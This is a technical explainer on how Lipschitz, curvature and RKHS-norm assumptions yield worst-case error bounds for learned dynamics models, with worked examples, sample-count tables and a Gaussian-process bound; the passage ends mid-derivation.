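# Regularity assumptions behind worst-case error bounds for learned dynamics models

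## What a worst-case error bound claims and why samples alone cannot give one

A dynamics model is a function that predicts how the state of a physical system will change. For example, it might predict where a drone will be in a tenth of a second, given its position, speed, tilt and motor commands. Engineers can derive such a function from the laws of mechanics when they know the forces well. When friction, airflow or contact make that impractical, they often fit a neural network or another flexible function to recorded measurements. The fitted function can match the measurements very closely and still be wrong at states nobody measured. A worst-case error bound is a number that limits how wrong it can be at those states. A safety proof about the fitted function does not apply to the machine without such a bound.

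Measurements alone never supply a worst-case error bound. A bound also needs a regularity assumption, which limits how quickly or irregularly the real system can vary between the measured points. This assumption usually contains a numerical constant, and much of the work of deriving a bound, or judging someone else's, is finding out where that constant came from.

### Plant, learned model and model error

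Control engineers call the real system the plant. Let x be its state, u the control input, and f the unknown function that governs it. In continuous time f gives the rate of change of the state, dx/dt = f(x, u); in discrete time it gives the next state. The learned model g is a function with the same inputs and outputs, and the samples are the finitely many points (x, u) at which someone has observed the value of f. The difference f − g at a given state and input is the model error. Knuth, Chou and colleagues (2020), in *Planning with Learned Dynamics*, who plan the motion of a robot arm and a quadrotor with learned models, state the aim in these terms: find a region D of states and inputs, and a number ε, such that

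‖f(x, u) − g(x, u)‖ ≤ ε for every (x, u) in D.

A common choice of g is a neural ODE (ordinary differential equation), in which a neural network takes a state and outputs its rate of change, and a numerical solver integrates that output into a trajectory. Janvier, Salomon and Meunier (2026), in *Jacobian Regularization Stabilizes Long-Term Integration of Neural Differential Equations*, describe two ways to train one. The direct way compares the network's output with the values of f, which must be available. The other compares the solver's trajectory with a recorded one, so recorded states are enough. When only states are recorded, any value of f at a sample must be estimated from the difference between successive states. The arguments below assume that the engineer has exact values, which is better information than recorded states provide.

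Suppose the engineer now wants to prove that the drone will not hit a wall in the next two seconds. Reachability analysis does this by computing a set that contains every state the system can reach from given starting states. Shen and Chou (2026), in *Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics*, built a tool that computes such sets for neural models and controllers fast enough to use while a robot is planning. The sets enclose all trajectories of g, but the plant's trajectory can leave them. Shen and Chou therefore write that their guarantees are "with respect to the learned dynamics", to which a user can add a bound on the model error. Stability proofs have the same gap, because learning from finitely many points has to support a property of the whole domain. *Learning neural controllers for nonlinear systems from data* (2026) describes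 error bounds that use Lipschitz constants (defined below) to connect a fitted network to formal verification.

The way to add the bound is to treat the model error as a disturbance. Suppose ‖f − g‖ ≤ ε on all of D, leave the control input aside, and consider the system

dx/dt = g(x) + d, with ‖d‖ ≤ ε,

where d can change from moment to moment in any way within its limit. As Mathiesen, Vertovec and colleagues (2025), in *Certified Neural Approximations of Nonlinear Dynamics*, explain, every trajectory of the plant is also a trajectory of this disturbed system: at each instant, choose d equal to f(x) − g(x). A proof that covers all disturbances up to size ε therefore covers the plant, for as long as the state stays in D. If the bound fails in even a small part of D, the required d exceeds its limit whenever the plant passes through that part, and the proof no longer applies. Mathiesen and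 colleagues could check the bound over whole domains because they had equations for f, or at least guaranteed linear bounds on it. With an unknown plant there is nothing to check the network against except the samples.

How far a given model error pushes the two trajectories apart depends on how quickly g varies from one state to the next. The standard measure of this is the Lipschitz constant. A number L is a Lipschitz constant of a function h on a domain if

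‖h(z₁) − h(z₂)‖ ≤ L ‖z₁ − z₂‖ for all z₁ and z₂ in the domain,

so that outputs differ by at most L times the distance between inputs. For a function of one variable, L limits the steepness of the graph. Any number larger than a Lipschitz constant is also one. The value depends on the domain: x² has the constant 2 on [−1, 1] and 20 on [−10, 10], and it has none on the whole line. Some continuous functions have none even on a bounded interval, such as √|x|, whose graph becomes vertical at zero.

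Janvier and colleagues use L, the Lipschitz constant of g, to bound the gap between trajectories. If the plant and the model start from the same state, then at time t they are at most (ε/L)(e^(Lt) − 1) apart, where ε is the largest model error. With ε = 0.01 and L = 2, the bound is about 0.03 after one unit of time and about 2 after three. The formula needs the largest error rather than the average, because the trajectory may stay in regions where the error is far above average.

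### Worst-case, high-probability and average guarantees

Papers on learned dynamics models use the word "guarantee" for different kinds of claims. A worst-case bound holds with certainty at every point of the domain, provided its assumptions are true. Other claims hold with some probability over the noise in the data, or describe the error at typical states.

When measurements are noisy, an error bound can either hold for all possible noise or hold with a stated probability. *Error Bounds For Gaussian Process Regression Under Bounded Support Noise* (Reed, Laurenti and Lahijanian, 2024) gives a bound of each kind for a Gaussian process, which predicts a function's value at a new point from a weighted sum of the measured values and estimates the uncertainty of that prediction. The paper assumes that the noise in each measurement never exceeds a known size. Both bounds cover the error that the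 prediction would have without noise, plus the error that the noise adds. The deterministic bound assumes that the noise takes its most harmful value in every sample at once. The probabilistic bound uses the fact that independent disturbances partly cancel to obtain a noise term that holds with probability at least 1 − δ. With δ = 0.05, if an engineer repeated the measurements many times with fresh noise, the bound would be valid at a given state in at least 95% of the repetitions.

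The noise-free part is the same in both bounds and relies on an assumed limit B on the RKHS norm of f, which measures how rough f is relative to the chosen kernel. The 5% therefore does not include the chance that the plant is rougher than the engineer assumed, and it is unreliable if B is too small.

Probabilistic error bounds also differ in whether the probability covers all states at once or each state separately. Reed and colleagues quote an older result by Chowdhury and Gopalan in which, with probability 1 − δ, the bound holds at all states simultaneously. Their own probabilistic theorem applies to each state separately. The chance of failure at any one x is at most δ, but different noise could cause failures at different states, so the chance of a failure somewhere can be larger. They also take the largest of these bounds over a region, but the probability attached to that single number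 still refers to one state at a time. A trajectory runs through infinitely many states, and a reachability proof needs the simultaneous form. *PAC One-Step Safety Certification for Black-Box Discrete-Time Stochastic Systems* (2025) similarly cautions that a pointwise bound does not automatically become a uniform one when the data determine which point to look at.

The average test error, which is the mean error over states kept out of training, is a weaker statement still, and the most common one. One of Mathiesen and colleagues' networks, which predicts 50 future states of a simple nonlinear system, had a mean squared error of 0.002 on its validation data. The square root is about 0.045, less than half their tolerance of 0.1. Their exhaustive check still found 29 counterexamples with an error above 0.1. The check certified 99.03% of the domain, so the failures were too rare to show in the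 average.

Random sampling can bound a model's error, with high confidence, on most of the domain but not all of it. *Data-Driven Formal Methods for Complex Dynamical Systems* (Samari, Abate and colleagues, 2026) surveys the scenario approach, in which an engineer draws states at random and concludes, with a chosen confidence, that a condition fails on at most a chosen fraction of the domain. In its simplest form, 449 uniform draws are enough to conclude with confidence 1 − 10⁻¹⁰ that the model error on at least 95% of the domain is no larger than the largest error among the draws. More draws shrink the remaining 5%, but no finite number brings it to zero, so Samari and colleagues object that rare and potentially critical violations remain possible. This matters especially for a controlled plant, because the controller may steer it into the same small region on every run, even if random draws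 rarely land there.

### Infinitely many plants fit the same samples

No algorithm can derive a worst-case error bound from samples alone. Milanese and Novara (2004) explain why in *Set Membership identification of nonlinear systems* by considering the set of all functions that could have generated the data. Because the data record f at only finitely many points, infinitely many functions produce the same data. Without an assumption on f, this set is unbounded even when every measurement is exact, so the data imply no finite bound on the error of g.

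Let f be any plant that fits the samples, and let b be any function that is zero at every sampled point but nonzero somewhere else. Then f + cb fits the samples equally well for every number c. Wherever b is nonzero, the error of g relative to f + cb grows without limit as c grows.

Assuming only that the plant is smooth does not give a worst-case error bound. For samples x₁, …, xₙ on a line, the polynomial (x − x₁)(x − x₂)⋯(x − xₙ) is smooth and zero at every sample. Any multiple of it can be added to a smooth candidate for the plant without changing the candidate's values at the samples, so the set of candidates is unbounded. Assuming that the slope is at most some known number in magnitude, such as 5, does bound the set on a bounded domain with at least one sample.

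A better training method does not help either. In approximation theory, *Approximation of Functions* (Krieg and Ullrich, 2026) calls a function like b a fooling function. Because b and −b give the same data, all zeros, any method returns the same answer for both and must be wrong about at least one of them by at least the height of b. Krieg and Ullrich define a method's worst-case error as its largest error over a class of functions. They argue that this measure also applies to an engineer with a single plant, because prior knowledge about the plant defines the class of functions it could be. The largest error over that class is the best bound that this knowledge can guarantee.

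Some kinds of prior knowledge make a constant unnecessary. If the plant is exactly linear, with n state variables and m inputs, then noise-free data that span all n + m directions determine its behaviour completely. Samari and colleagues use this result to analyse such systems from a single recorded trajectory. If a plant with one state variable is known to be increasing, its value between two neighbouring samples lies between the two measured values. But people use neural networks mostly when they lack such structural knowledge. Reed and colleagues warn that the problem can be ill-posed when f is entirely unknown, and *PAC One-Step Safety Certification for Black-Box Discrete-Time Stochastic Systems* calls strong safety guarantees "generally infeasible" when constants such as Lipschitz constants are unknown.

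### A bump between two samples

A small example makes the problem concrete. Let the state be a single number x in [−1, 1], with no control input. There are 21 samples, at −1, −0.9, −0.8 and so on up to 1, and the learned model agrees with the plant exactly at all of them. Between 0.3 and 0.4, however, the model error is a triangular bump of height 1:

f(x) − g(x) = max(0, 1 − 20 |x − 0.35|).

Everywhere else it is zero. The bump has a half-width of 0.05, so its sides have a slope of 1/0.05 = 20.

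The model's error is zero at all 21 samples, so holding some of them back as a test set would not reveal the true worst error, which is 1. Testing at new random states gives the engineer a better chance of finding the bump, but not a reliable one. The bump covers 5% of the domain, so 21 uniformly random states all miss it about a third of the time, and the average absolute error over the whole domain is only 0.025. If the bump had the same height but a hundredth of the width, with a slope of 2,000, 449 random states would all miss it about four times in five.

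Suppose the learned model has the vector field g(x) = −x. Its state decays towards zero from any start, and from x = 0.5 it provably falls below 0.1 within 1.7 units of time. From 0.5, the plant follows the model down to 0.4, where the bump begins to push the other way. It then settles at about 0.38, where the two effects cancel, and never reaches 0.1. The conclusion proved for g is therefore false for f, even though the proof is correct and the data are exact.

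One more sample at 0.35 would reveal this bump but leave two gaps of width 0.05, and a bump of height 1 fits into either of them if its slope is 40. In the original grid, where the error must return to zero at points 0.1 apart, a bump of height h needs a slope of at least 20h. The samples are compatible with a bump of any height, such as 10 with a slope of 200 or 1,000 with a slope of 20,000.

A limit on the slope excludes the bump. If the engineer knows that the model error has a Lipschitz constant of 2, the error between the samples cannot exceed 0.1. The general Lipschitz error formula uses the same idea. A limit on the RKHS norm works in a similar way, since a tall and narrow feature has a large norm. Either limit has to concern the plant in some way. In the example, the learned model has a Lipschitz constant of 1, which can be determined from g. The plant's constant is 21 and the model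 error's is 20, and neither can be determined from g or the samples.

### Function class, constant and coverage

Unless the plant has a special structure such as linearity, a worst-case bound from samples combines a function class, a constant that limits the class, and a measure of how well the samples cover the domain. In the example, the class consists of functions with limited slope, and the constant is L. The fill distance, also called the dispersion or covering radius, measures coverage. It is the largest distance from any point of the domain to its nearest sample, which is 0.05 for 21 points spaced 0.1 apart on [−1, 1].

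The fill distance depends only on the sample positions and the domain, so an engineer can compute it, or at least an upper limit on it, without knowing anything about f, and can collect more samples if it is too large. For the Lipschitz constant, Samari and colleagues point out that a function with such a constant near each point of a closed and bounded domain also has one for the whole domain. This result doesn't give the constant's value. In the example, the 21 samples are consistent with both a model error that is zero everywhere, with a constant of 0, and the bump, with a constant of 20. Data can show that a constant is too small, but Milanese and Novara stress that a constant consistent with the data so far may be contradicted by later data. The engineer therefore has to assume a constant on grounds that come from outside the samples.

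## Turning a Lipschitz constant into an error bound

Write e = f − g for the model error and z = (x, u) for a state and input taken together. Suppose L is a Lipschitz constant of e on the domain D. For any point z in D and any sample z̄, adding and subtracting e(z̄) and applying the triangle inequality gives

‖e(z)‖ ≤ ‖e(z) − e(z̄)‖ + ‖e(z̄)‖ ≤ L ‖z − z̄‖ + ‖e(z̄)‖.

The term L ‖z − z̄‖ limits how much the error can change between the sample and z. The term ‖e(z̄)‖ is the training error at the sample, which the engineer can compute. Now let z̄ be the sample nearest to z. Its distance from z is at most the fill distance h, and its training error is at most the largest training error e_max. Therefore

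‖f(x, u) − g(x, u)‖ ≤ L h + e_max for every (x, u) in D.

Knuth and colleagues illustrate the formula on a plant with one state variable and no input, using a straight line as the learned model on the interval [−1, 2]. In this example, L = 0.1919, h = 0.3633 and e_max = 0.1161, so the bound is 0.1919 × 0.3633 + 0.1161 ≈ 0.186. More than half of the bound is training error, which a better-fitting model would remove but denser sampling would not.

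For the hidden bump of the previous section, L = 20, h = 0.05 and e_max = 0, so the bound is 20 × 0.05 = 1, exactly the height of the bump. For any set of samples, the function equal to L times the distance to the nearest sample also reaches the bound. It has Lipschitz constant L, vanishes at every sample and equals L h at the point farthest from the samples. So when the fit is exact, no smaller bound follows from L and h alone.

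The formula can be loose when the model fits the training data imperfectly, because it adds the largest training error to the widest gap even if the two lie far apart. An engineer can avoid this by computing, at each z, L ‖z − zᵢ‖ + ‖e(zᵢ)‖ for every sample zᵢ and taking the smallest result.

Knuth and colleagues' simulations give an idea of how loose the bound is in practice. Their controller picks each input so that the learned model predicts exactly the planned next state, which means that the distance between the planned and the actual next state is the model error at that step. On a system with two state variables, the largest such distance over 70 start and goal pairs was 0.199, against a bound of 0.215. For a robot arm moving around an obstacle it was 0.107 against 0.111, but for a quadrotor it was only about 0.01 against 0.134. (They estimated L from extra samples, using extreme-value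 statistics.)

All these numbers apply to a single step, or to the rate of change at a single instant. The exponential formula in the previous section extends a bound on the rate of change to a whole trajectory. *Unrolled gradients in disguise* (2026) gives a sharper version that uses the error along the plant's path instead of the largest error.

### The constant of the plant, of the model and of their difference

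The formula uses the Lipschitz constant of f − g, and people more often have separate limits on f and on g. If L_f and L_g are Lipschitz constants of the two functions, the triangle inequality shows that L_f + L_g is one for their difference:

‖e(z₁) − e(z₂)‖ ≤ ‖f(z₁) − f(z₂)‖ + ‖g(z₁) − g(z₂)‖ ≤ (L_f + L_g) ‖z₁ − z₂‖.

*Neural Lyapunov Control of Unknown Nonlinear Systems with Stability Guarantees* (Zhou, De Sterck and colleagues, 2022) uses this version to prove that a controller designed on a learned model also stabilises the plant. Its bound is L_f h + e_max + L_g h. The paper computes L_g with LipSDP, which derives an upper limit on a network's Lipschitz constant from its weights by solving an optimisation problem. It assumes a known value for L_f, since the plant has no weights to inspect.

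The same split appears in *Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning for Energy-Efficient HVAC Control in Multi-Zone Residential Buildings* (2026). The paper applies LipSDP to its controller network, which gives a smaller constant than the simpler method of multiplying the largest factors by which each layer can stretch its input. The building is simulated in EnergyPlus, and no formula for its constants was available, so the paper estimates them from pairs of recorded transitions.

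Using the sum L_f + L_g loosens the bound only slightly when the model is bad, but a lot when it is good. In the bump example, L_f = 21 and L_g = 1, so the sum gives a bound of 22 × 0.05 = 1.1 instead of 1. For the plant f(x) = −10x + 0.1 sin(5x) and the model g(x) = −10x, with the same 21 samples on [−1, 1], the true worst error is 0.1, and the largest error at a sample is just below that. The difference f − g has Lipschitz constant 0.5, which gives a bound of about 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.125. The separate constants are 10.5 and 10, so their sum gives a bound of about 0.1 + 20.5 × 0.05 = 1.125, which is nine times as large.

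Better training does not solve this problem. Zhou and colleagues prove that a network with one hidden layer can approximate f as closely as desired with a Lipschitz constant barely above that of f. Even for such a network, the sum is about 2L_f, so the bound is about 2L_f h. A lookup table that returns the measured value at the nearest sample has an error of at most L_f h if the measurements are exact. An engineer who can justify only the sum therefore has a weaker guarantee for a very accurate network than for a lookup table.

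A small constant for f − g avoids the loss, but it is a stronger premise. As Milanese and Novara point out, a bound on the gradient of f − g limits how much the plant's gradient can differ from the model's at every point, including unsampled points. Sometimes there is a physical reason to believe this premise. In Knuth and colleagues' quadrotor, the next state is the present state plus a small change that depends on the input. With zero input the state doesn't change, so f has a constant of at least 1. They also built the present state into g as a term, so L_f + L_g is at least 2, but this term cancels in f − g, for which they estimated a constant of about 0.22.

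It is easy to use the Lipschitz constant of the wrong function. *Data-Driven Reachability of Nonlinear Lipschitz Systems via Koopman Operator Embeddings* (Naderi, Hafez and colleagues, 2026) fits a model that is linear in transformed coordinates, measures its prediction error on the data, and extends the result to unsampled states with a margin of L_f h/2 in each direction. Under the paper's own inequality, f can change by L_f h between a sample and a nearby state, which is twice the margin, and the output of the model g also changes over that distance. For one-step predictions, the triangle inequality gives a margin of (L_f + L_g) h. The smaller margin fails, for example, when f(x) = x, g(x) = −x and the only sample is at 0. The error at distance h is then 2h, but the margin is only h/2.

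### Upper and lower envelopes

The fill-distance formula uses one sample at a time. Milanese and Novara combine all of them, and they allow for noise. Consider one component of f, so that the output is a single number. The measurement at zᵢ is yᵢ, and it differs from f(zᵢ) by at most a known amount η. Define

f⁺(z) = the smallest of yᵢ + η + L_f ‖z − zᵢ‖ over all samples i,

f⁻(z) = the largest of yᵢ − η − L_f ‖z − zᵢ‖ over all samples i.

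The graph of each expression in the first line is an upward-opening cone with its tip at a sample, and at each point f⁺ equals the height of the lowest cone.

The plant lies between the two envelopes. For any z and any sample i, the Lipschitz constant gives f(z) ≤ f(zᵢ) + L_f ‖z − zᵢ‖, and the noise limit gives f(zᵢ) ≤ yᵢ + η, so f(z) ≤ yᵢ + η + L_f ‖z − zᵢ‖. This holds for every i, so it holds for the smallest right-hand side, which is f⁺(z). The argument for f⁻ is the same with the signs reversed.

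Tightening the envelopes requires further assumptions, because the plant could be f⁺ itself. Each cone has Lipschitz constant L_f, so their minimum, f⁺, does too. At a sample zⱼ, f⁺ is at most yⱼ + η, because the cone centered there has that height. It is also at least yⱼ − η, because f is at least that high at zⱼ and f⁺ is never below f. So f⁺ satisfies both premises, and any upper limit below it would exclude a possible plant. The same argument, reversed, applies to f⁻. Milanese and Novara assume a differentiable plant, which rules out the kinks where cones meet, but they show that differentiable functions satisfying the premises come arbitrarily close to the envelopes. The argument assumes that L_f and η are compatible with the data, which the engineer can test.

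Suppose the samples are at 0 and 1, with measured values 0 and 0.6, L_f = 1 and η = 0.1. At the midpoint, the upper envelope is the smaller of 0.6 and 1.2, and the lower envelope is the larger of −0.6 and 0, so f(0.5) is between 0 and 0.6. With the sample at 0 alone, f(0.5) could be anywhere from −0.6 to 0.6. Adding the sample at 1 halves this interval, because f(1) must be at least 0.5 and f can rise by at most 0.5 between the midpoint and 1, so f(0.5) cannot be negative.

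Milanese and Novara's central estimate is the average of the two envelopes, 0.3 in this example. Its error at z is at most half the gap between them. No other estimate has a better guarantee, since any other number is farther from one of the envelopes, and the plant may lie on either. Milanese and Novara prove this optimality for the largest error over the domain, the average error and the other L_p measures. In one dimension, the central estimate is made of straight pieces that are flat or have slope L_f or −L_f. When the assumed constant is far too large, the estimate depends almost entirely on the nearest samples. In the limit, the method predicts from only the closest measurements, as the title of *NSM Converges to a k-NN Regressor Under Loose Lipschitz Estimates* (2020) indicates.

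An engineer who wants to keep a neural network g can use the envelopes to bound its error. If the assumed Lipschitz constant is for f, the error at z is at most the larger of f⁺(z) − g(z) and g(z) − f⁻(z). This bound is never looser than the one that uses L_f + L_g, but the engineer must maximize it over the whole domain. If the assumed constant is for f − g, the envelopes are built from the residuals yᵢ − g(zᵢ) instead of the measurements. Milanese and Novara propose this, and *Nonlinear system identification in Sobolev spaces* (Novara, Nicolì and Calafiore, 2019) builds its bounds the same way. With noisy data, e_max in the fill-distance formula becomes the largest residual plus η, because the true error at a data point can exceed the residual by as much as η.

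The same construction is also called Lipschitz interpolation or kinky inference. Calliess (2017), in *Lazily Adapted Constant Kinky Inference for Nonparametric Regression and Model-Reference Adaptive Control*, extends it to Hölder continuous functions, whose outputs differ by at most a constant times a power of the distance between inputs. The function √|x|, which has no Lipschitz constant near zero, satisfies this condition with constant 1 and power 1/2. Extra data reduces the error more slowly than in the Lipschitz case. For this function, a fill distance of 0.05 gives an error of up to √0.05 ≈ 0.22, and halving the error takes four times as many samples on a line. Calliess states that the bounds around a prediction still require a limit on the true constant to be known beforehand, as in the Lipschitz case.

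### How many samples the bound requires

Suppose the domain is the unit cube in d dimensions, where d is the number of states and inputs combined, and distance is the largest difference in any coordinate (the sup norm). Suppose also that the model error has Lipschitz constant L = 10 in this norm and that the model fits the samples exactly. Guaranteeing an error of at most 0.1 requires 10h ≤ 0.1, so the fill distance h can be at most 0.01. Each sample then covers a cube with sides of 0.02, so covering the domain takes 50 samples along each axis, or 50^d in total. No arrangement uses fewer, because each sample covers a volume of only 0.02^d.

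| Dimensions d | Samples for L = 10 | Samples for L = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 5 |
| 2 | 2,500 | 25 |
| 3 | 125,000 | 125 |
| 6 | 15.6 billion | 15,625 |
| 12 | 2.4 × 10²⁰ | 244 million |

Halving the target error doubles the number of samples along each axis, which multiplies the total by 64 when d = 6. Doubling the Lipschitz constant has the same effect, so replacing the constant of f − g with a sum twice as large requires 64 times as much data. A model good enough to justify L = 1 instead of L = 10 requires a millionth as much data.

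The constant and the fill distance must use the same norm. In the Euclidean norm, the centre of a grid cell with side s is s√d/2 from the corners, compared with s/2 in the max norm. With a Euclidean constant of 10, a plain grid in six dimensions needs 123 points per axis, or about 3.5 trillion in total.

Knuth and colleagues' quadrotor has six states and six inputs. They trained on 9 million samples, which is equivalent to a grid with fewer than four points along each of the twelve dimensions, and still obtained an error bound of 0.134. This was possible because f − g has a small Lipschitz constant and the domain was limited to states close to hovering.

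They also use a domain D that is a union of balls of radius r around training points, rather than a whole box, so its fill distance is at most r. For one task with the seven-joint arm, 2,475 samples near recorded expert motions gave a bound of 0.111. A gradient bound on D is enough to supply the constant, even if D has holes, because the proof compares each point only with the centre of a ball that contains it.

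The machine then has to stay inside D. Since the next state can miss the prediction by ε = L h + e_max, a plan must stay at least ε from the edge of D. If L < 1 and r > e_max/(1 − L), then ε is smaller than r, and any planned point within r − ε of a training point is far enough inside. In the one-dimensional example, r must exceed 0.1161/0.8081 ≈ 0.144. In simulations of the system with two state variables, a planner that ignored the boundary had an average worst tracking error of 8.7, compared with 0.10 for the planner that accounted for it.

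### Constants for separate coordinates and regions

A single Lipschitz constant bounds the slope everywhere by its value in the steepest direction at the steepest point. If the engineer knows a limit Lᵢ on the slope of f − g along each coordinate, the error can change by at most the sum of Lᵢ times the distance moved along coordinate i. Suppose L₁ = 10 and L₂ = 0.1 on the unit square. A row of 100 samples along the first coordinate, all at the middle of the second, guarantees an error of at most 10 × 0.005 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.1. With a single sup-norm constant of 10.1, the same target takes about 2,600 samples. Milanese and Novara pursue the same gain by stretching each coordinate in proportion to the steepest slope along it, but they take the slopes from a preliminary model, so the scaled constant is only as reliable as that model. Some choice of scale is necessary anyway when the coordinates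 have different units, such as metres, radians and newtons.

The Lipschitz constant can also differ between regions. Suppose f − g has a constant of 10 on a tenth of the unit interval and 1 on the rest. Ten samples, five in each part, then guarantee an error of at most 0.1, while a constant of 10 throughout would require 50. Milanese and Novara warn that suitable regions may not be easy to find. They recommend subtracting an approximate model instead, since a single bound on the slope of f − g already lets the bound on the slope of f vary from place to place.

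Djeumou, Vinod and colleagues (2020), in *On-The-Fly Control of Unknown Smooth Systems from Limited Data*, show how much other knowledge about the slopes can help when data are very scarce. They consider systems of the form dx/dt = f(x) + G(x)u and assume a separate Lipschitz constant for every entry of f and G. One example is a unicycle, whose state is its position and heading and whose inputs are speed and turning rate. From 15 samples recorded over 1.5 seconds, they compute an interval that contains the rate of change at every state. So few samples are enough because they also assume that the rate of change does not depend on position, so only the distance in heading matters. By the count in the table, this reduces the number of dimensions from three to one and the number of samples from 125,000 to 50.

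Knowing the sign of a slope also tightens the bound. If exact measurements give 0 at x = 0 and 0.2 at x = 1, and the slope is between −1 and 1, the value at the midpoint is between −0.3 and 0.5. If the function never decreases, the slope is between 0 and 1 and the midpoint value is between 0 and 0.2, an interval a quarter as wide. Djeumou and colleagues use such limits on the partial derivatives, which would otherwise range from −L to L, when they compute the states the plant can reach. They also subtract terms known from physics (for example, the rate of change of position is velocity) and apply the Lipschitz constants only to the remainder. In their unicycle example, the computed sets shrink with each added piece of knowledge. *On-The-Fly Control of Unknown Systems* (2020), by the same group, extends the method to measurements with bounded noise.

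The constants in these experiments are valid because the experimenters know the equations that the algorithm treats as unknown. For instance, the unicycle's entries cos θ and sin θ have a true Lipschitz constant of 1, and the experimenters give the algorithm 1.1. The results show how useful good constants are, but an engineer with a real machine would have to find them some other way. Djeumou and colleagues note that estimating the constants from data weakens the guarantees.

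### Bounded second derivatives

A limit on how quickly the slope changes gives a bound that shrinks much faster as samples are added. Suppose the gradient of one component of e = f − g has the Lipschitz constant M. For a twice-differentiable function, this means that the curvature in any direction is at most M. Let z lie inside a simplex whose corners zᵢ are samples (an interval in one dimension, a triangle in two), and write z as a weighted average of the corners with weights wᵢ. At each corner, e(zᵢ) differs from its straight-line prediction e(z) + ∇e(z)·(zᵢ − z) by at most (M/2)‖zᵢ − z‖². In the weighted average over the corners the gradient terms cancel, because the average of zᵢ − z is zero. What remains is

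|e(z)| ≤ e_max + (M/2) × the weighted average of ‖zᵢ − z‖².

*Some Sharp Error Bounds for Multivariate Linear Interpolation and Extrapolation* (Cao, Wen and Yuan, 2022) analyses the second term, the worst error of linear interpolation between the corners. No smaller bound is possible inside the simplex, because the function (M/2)‖z‖² attains it. On a line with samples a distance s apart, the term is at most Ms²/8. Halving the spacing therefore divides this bound by four, whereas it only halves the Lipschitz term L h. An error of 1 between samples 0.1 apart requires a curvature of at least 800, and halving the spacing raises this to 3,200.

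On a grid in d dimensions, the second term is at most Mds²/8. With M = 10, an exact fit and a target of 0.1, the grid needs 36 samples for d = 2 and a million for d = 6, whereas the Lipschitz bound with L = 10 requires 2,500 and 15.6 billion. M and L have different units, so the comparison depends on their values. With M = 100, for example, the six-dimensional grid needs about 595 million samples. Whatever the values, the number of samples grows more slowly with dimension than under the Lipschitz bound, and halving the target for d = 6 multiplies it by about 8 instead of 64.

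The advantage shrinks outside the region enclosed by the samples. Cao and colleagues show that the error there depends on where the point lies relative to the simplex, and that sharp bounds are much harder to derive. In one dimension with spacing s, the interpolation error at a distance s beyond the last sample can reach Ms², eight times the maximum between samples.

Like L, the constant M has a model part and a plant part. Wei, Krishnamurthy and Khorrami (2026), in *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks*, derive explicit limits on the second and third derivatives of a class of networks, and a dynamics model built from such networks would have a certified M_g. A ReLU network consists of flat pieces joined at kinks, so it has no finite M_g unless it is a single flat piece on the domain. The plant part M_f remains an assumption, and fewer machines satisfy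 it than satisfy the Lipschitz assumption. For example, a spring that pushes only when a part touches it produces a force with a kink at the moment of contact. That force has a Lipschitz constant, the spring's stiffness, but no finite limit on its curvature.

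## Turning an RKHS norm bound into a Gaussian-process error bound

A Lipschitz constant limits how steep a function can be at any point. An RKHS norm bound limits the function's norm, a single number that measures its size and roughness over the whole domain. The norm depends on a kernel, which the engineer chooses. Let x now denote the state and input together, and let f be one scalar-valued component of the plant.

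### Kernels and the RKHS norm

A kernel k(x, x′) assigns a number to each pair of inputs, which expresses how strongly it ties together a function's values at the two inputs. Three common kernels depend only on the distance r between the inputs and on a lengthscale ℓ, the distance over which the tie weakens:

- the exponential kernel, exp(−r/ℓ);
- the Matérn-3/2 kernel, (1 + √3 r/ℓ) exp(−√3 r/ℓ);
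- the squared-exponential kernel, exp(−r²/ℓ²).

Fixing one input of the kernel at x′ gives a function of the other input, k(·, x′), whose graph is a hump centred at x′. Weighted sums of humps with different centres have the form a₁k(·, x₁) + … + aₘk(·, xₘ). The squared norm of such a function is the sum of aᵢaⱼk(xᵢ, xⱼ) over all pairs i and j, and a function k is a kernel only if this sum is never negative. The reproducing kernel Hilbert space, or RKHS, contains all these functions and their limits. Each kernel has exactly one such space (Kanagawa, Hennig and colleagues, 2025, *Gaussian Processes and Reproducing Kernel Hilbert Spaces*).

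The space also has an inner product ⟨f₁, f₂⟩, which works like the dot product of vectors, with ‖f‖² = ⟨f, f⟩. Its defining feature is the reproducing property:

f(x) = ⟨f, k(·, x)⟩ for every f in the space and every x.

For the exponential kernel with ℓ = 1 on the interval [−1, 1], the norm has an explicit formula:

‖f‖² = ½ (f(−1)² + f(1)²) + ½ ∫ (f′(x)² + f(x)²) dx.

A function therefore has a large norm if its values are large or if it is steep over a large part of the interval. For smoother kernels, the norm also depends on higher derivatives. The Matérn kernels have a smoothness parameter α, which is 1/2 for the exponential kernel and 3/2 for the second kernel in the list. Kanagawa and colleagues explain that, with d inputs, the norm of a Matérn kernel's RKHS is comparable to the combined size of all derivatives up to order α + d/2, with size measured by the square root of the integral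 of the square. The squared-exponential kernel is the limit as α goes to infinity, and its RKHS contains only infinitely differentiable functions.

A norm bound B is meaningful only for a fully specified kernel, including its lengthscale and output variance. For example, multiplying a kernel by 4 halves the norm of every function in its RKHS.

### Gaussian-process regression

A Gaussian process is a random function whose values at any finite set of inputs have a joint Gaussian distribution. In the simplest case its mean is zero everywhere, and the covariance of its values at x and x′ is k(x, x′). Gaussian-process regression treats the unknown f as one draw from this distribution and computes the conditional distribution of its other values given the measurements.

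Let y be the column of n measurements, K the n × n matrix with entries k(xᵢ, xⱼ), and κ(x) the column with entries k(xᵢ, x). If the measurement noise is Gaussian with variance λ, the distribution of f(x) given the data has mean and variance

m_λ(x) = κ(x)ᵀ (K + λI)⁻¹ y,

σ_λ(x)² = k(x, x) − κ(x)ᵀ (K + λI)⁻¹ κ(x).

The mean m_λ is the prediction. The posterior standard deviation σ_λ is small near the samples and grows with distance from them. Like the fill distance, it depends on where the samples are but not on the measured values.

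With exact measurements, λ is zero and the prediction s passes through every sample. The function s is the minimum-norm interpolant, meaning it has the smallest norm of all functions in the RKHS that pass through the samples. The corresponding standard deviation P is called the power function in approximation theory. Both s and P can be defined without probability, which is why a Gaussian process's standard deviation can appear in a worst-case bound.

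### The bound for exact measurements

Suppose f belongs to the RKHS and ‖f‖ ≤ B. The prediction at x is a weighted sum of the measured values, s(x) = Σ wᵢ f(xᵢ), with the weights w = K⁻¹κ(x). The reproducing property turns each value of f into an inner product, so

f(x) − s(x) = ⟨f, k(·, x) − Σ wᵢ k(·, xᵢ)⟩.

The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality states that an inner product is at most the product of the two norms. The first norm is at most B. The square of the second is

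k(x, x) − 2wᵀκ(x) + wᵀKw = k(x, x) − κ(x)ᵀK⁻¹κ(x) = P(x)².

Therefore

|f(x) − s(x)| ≤ B P(x) for every x.

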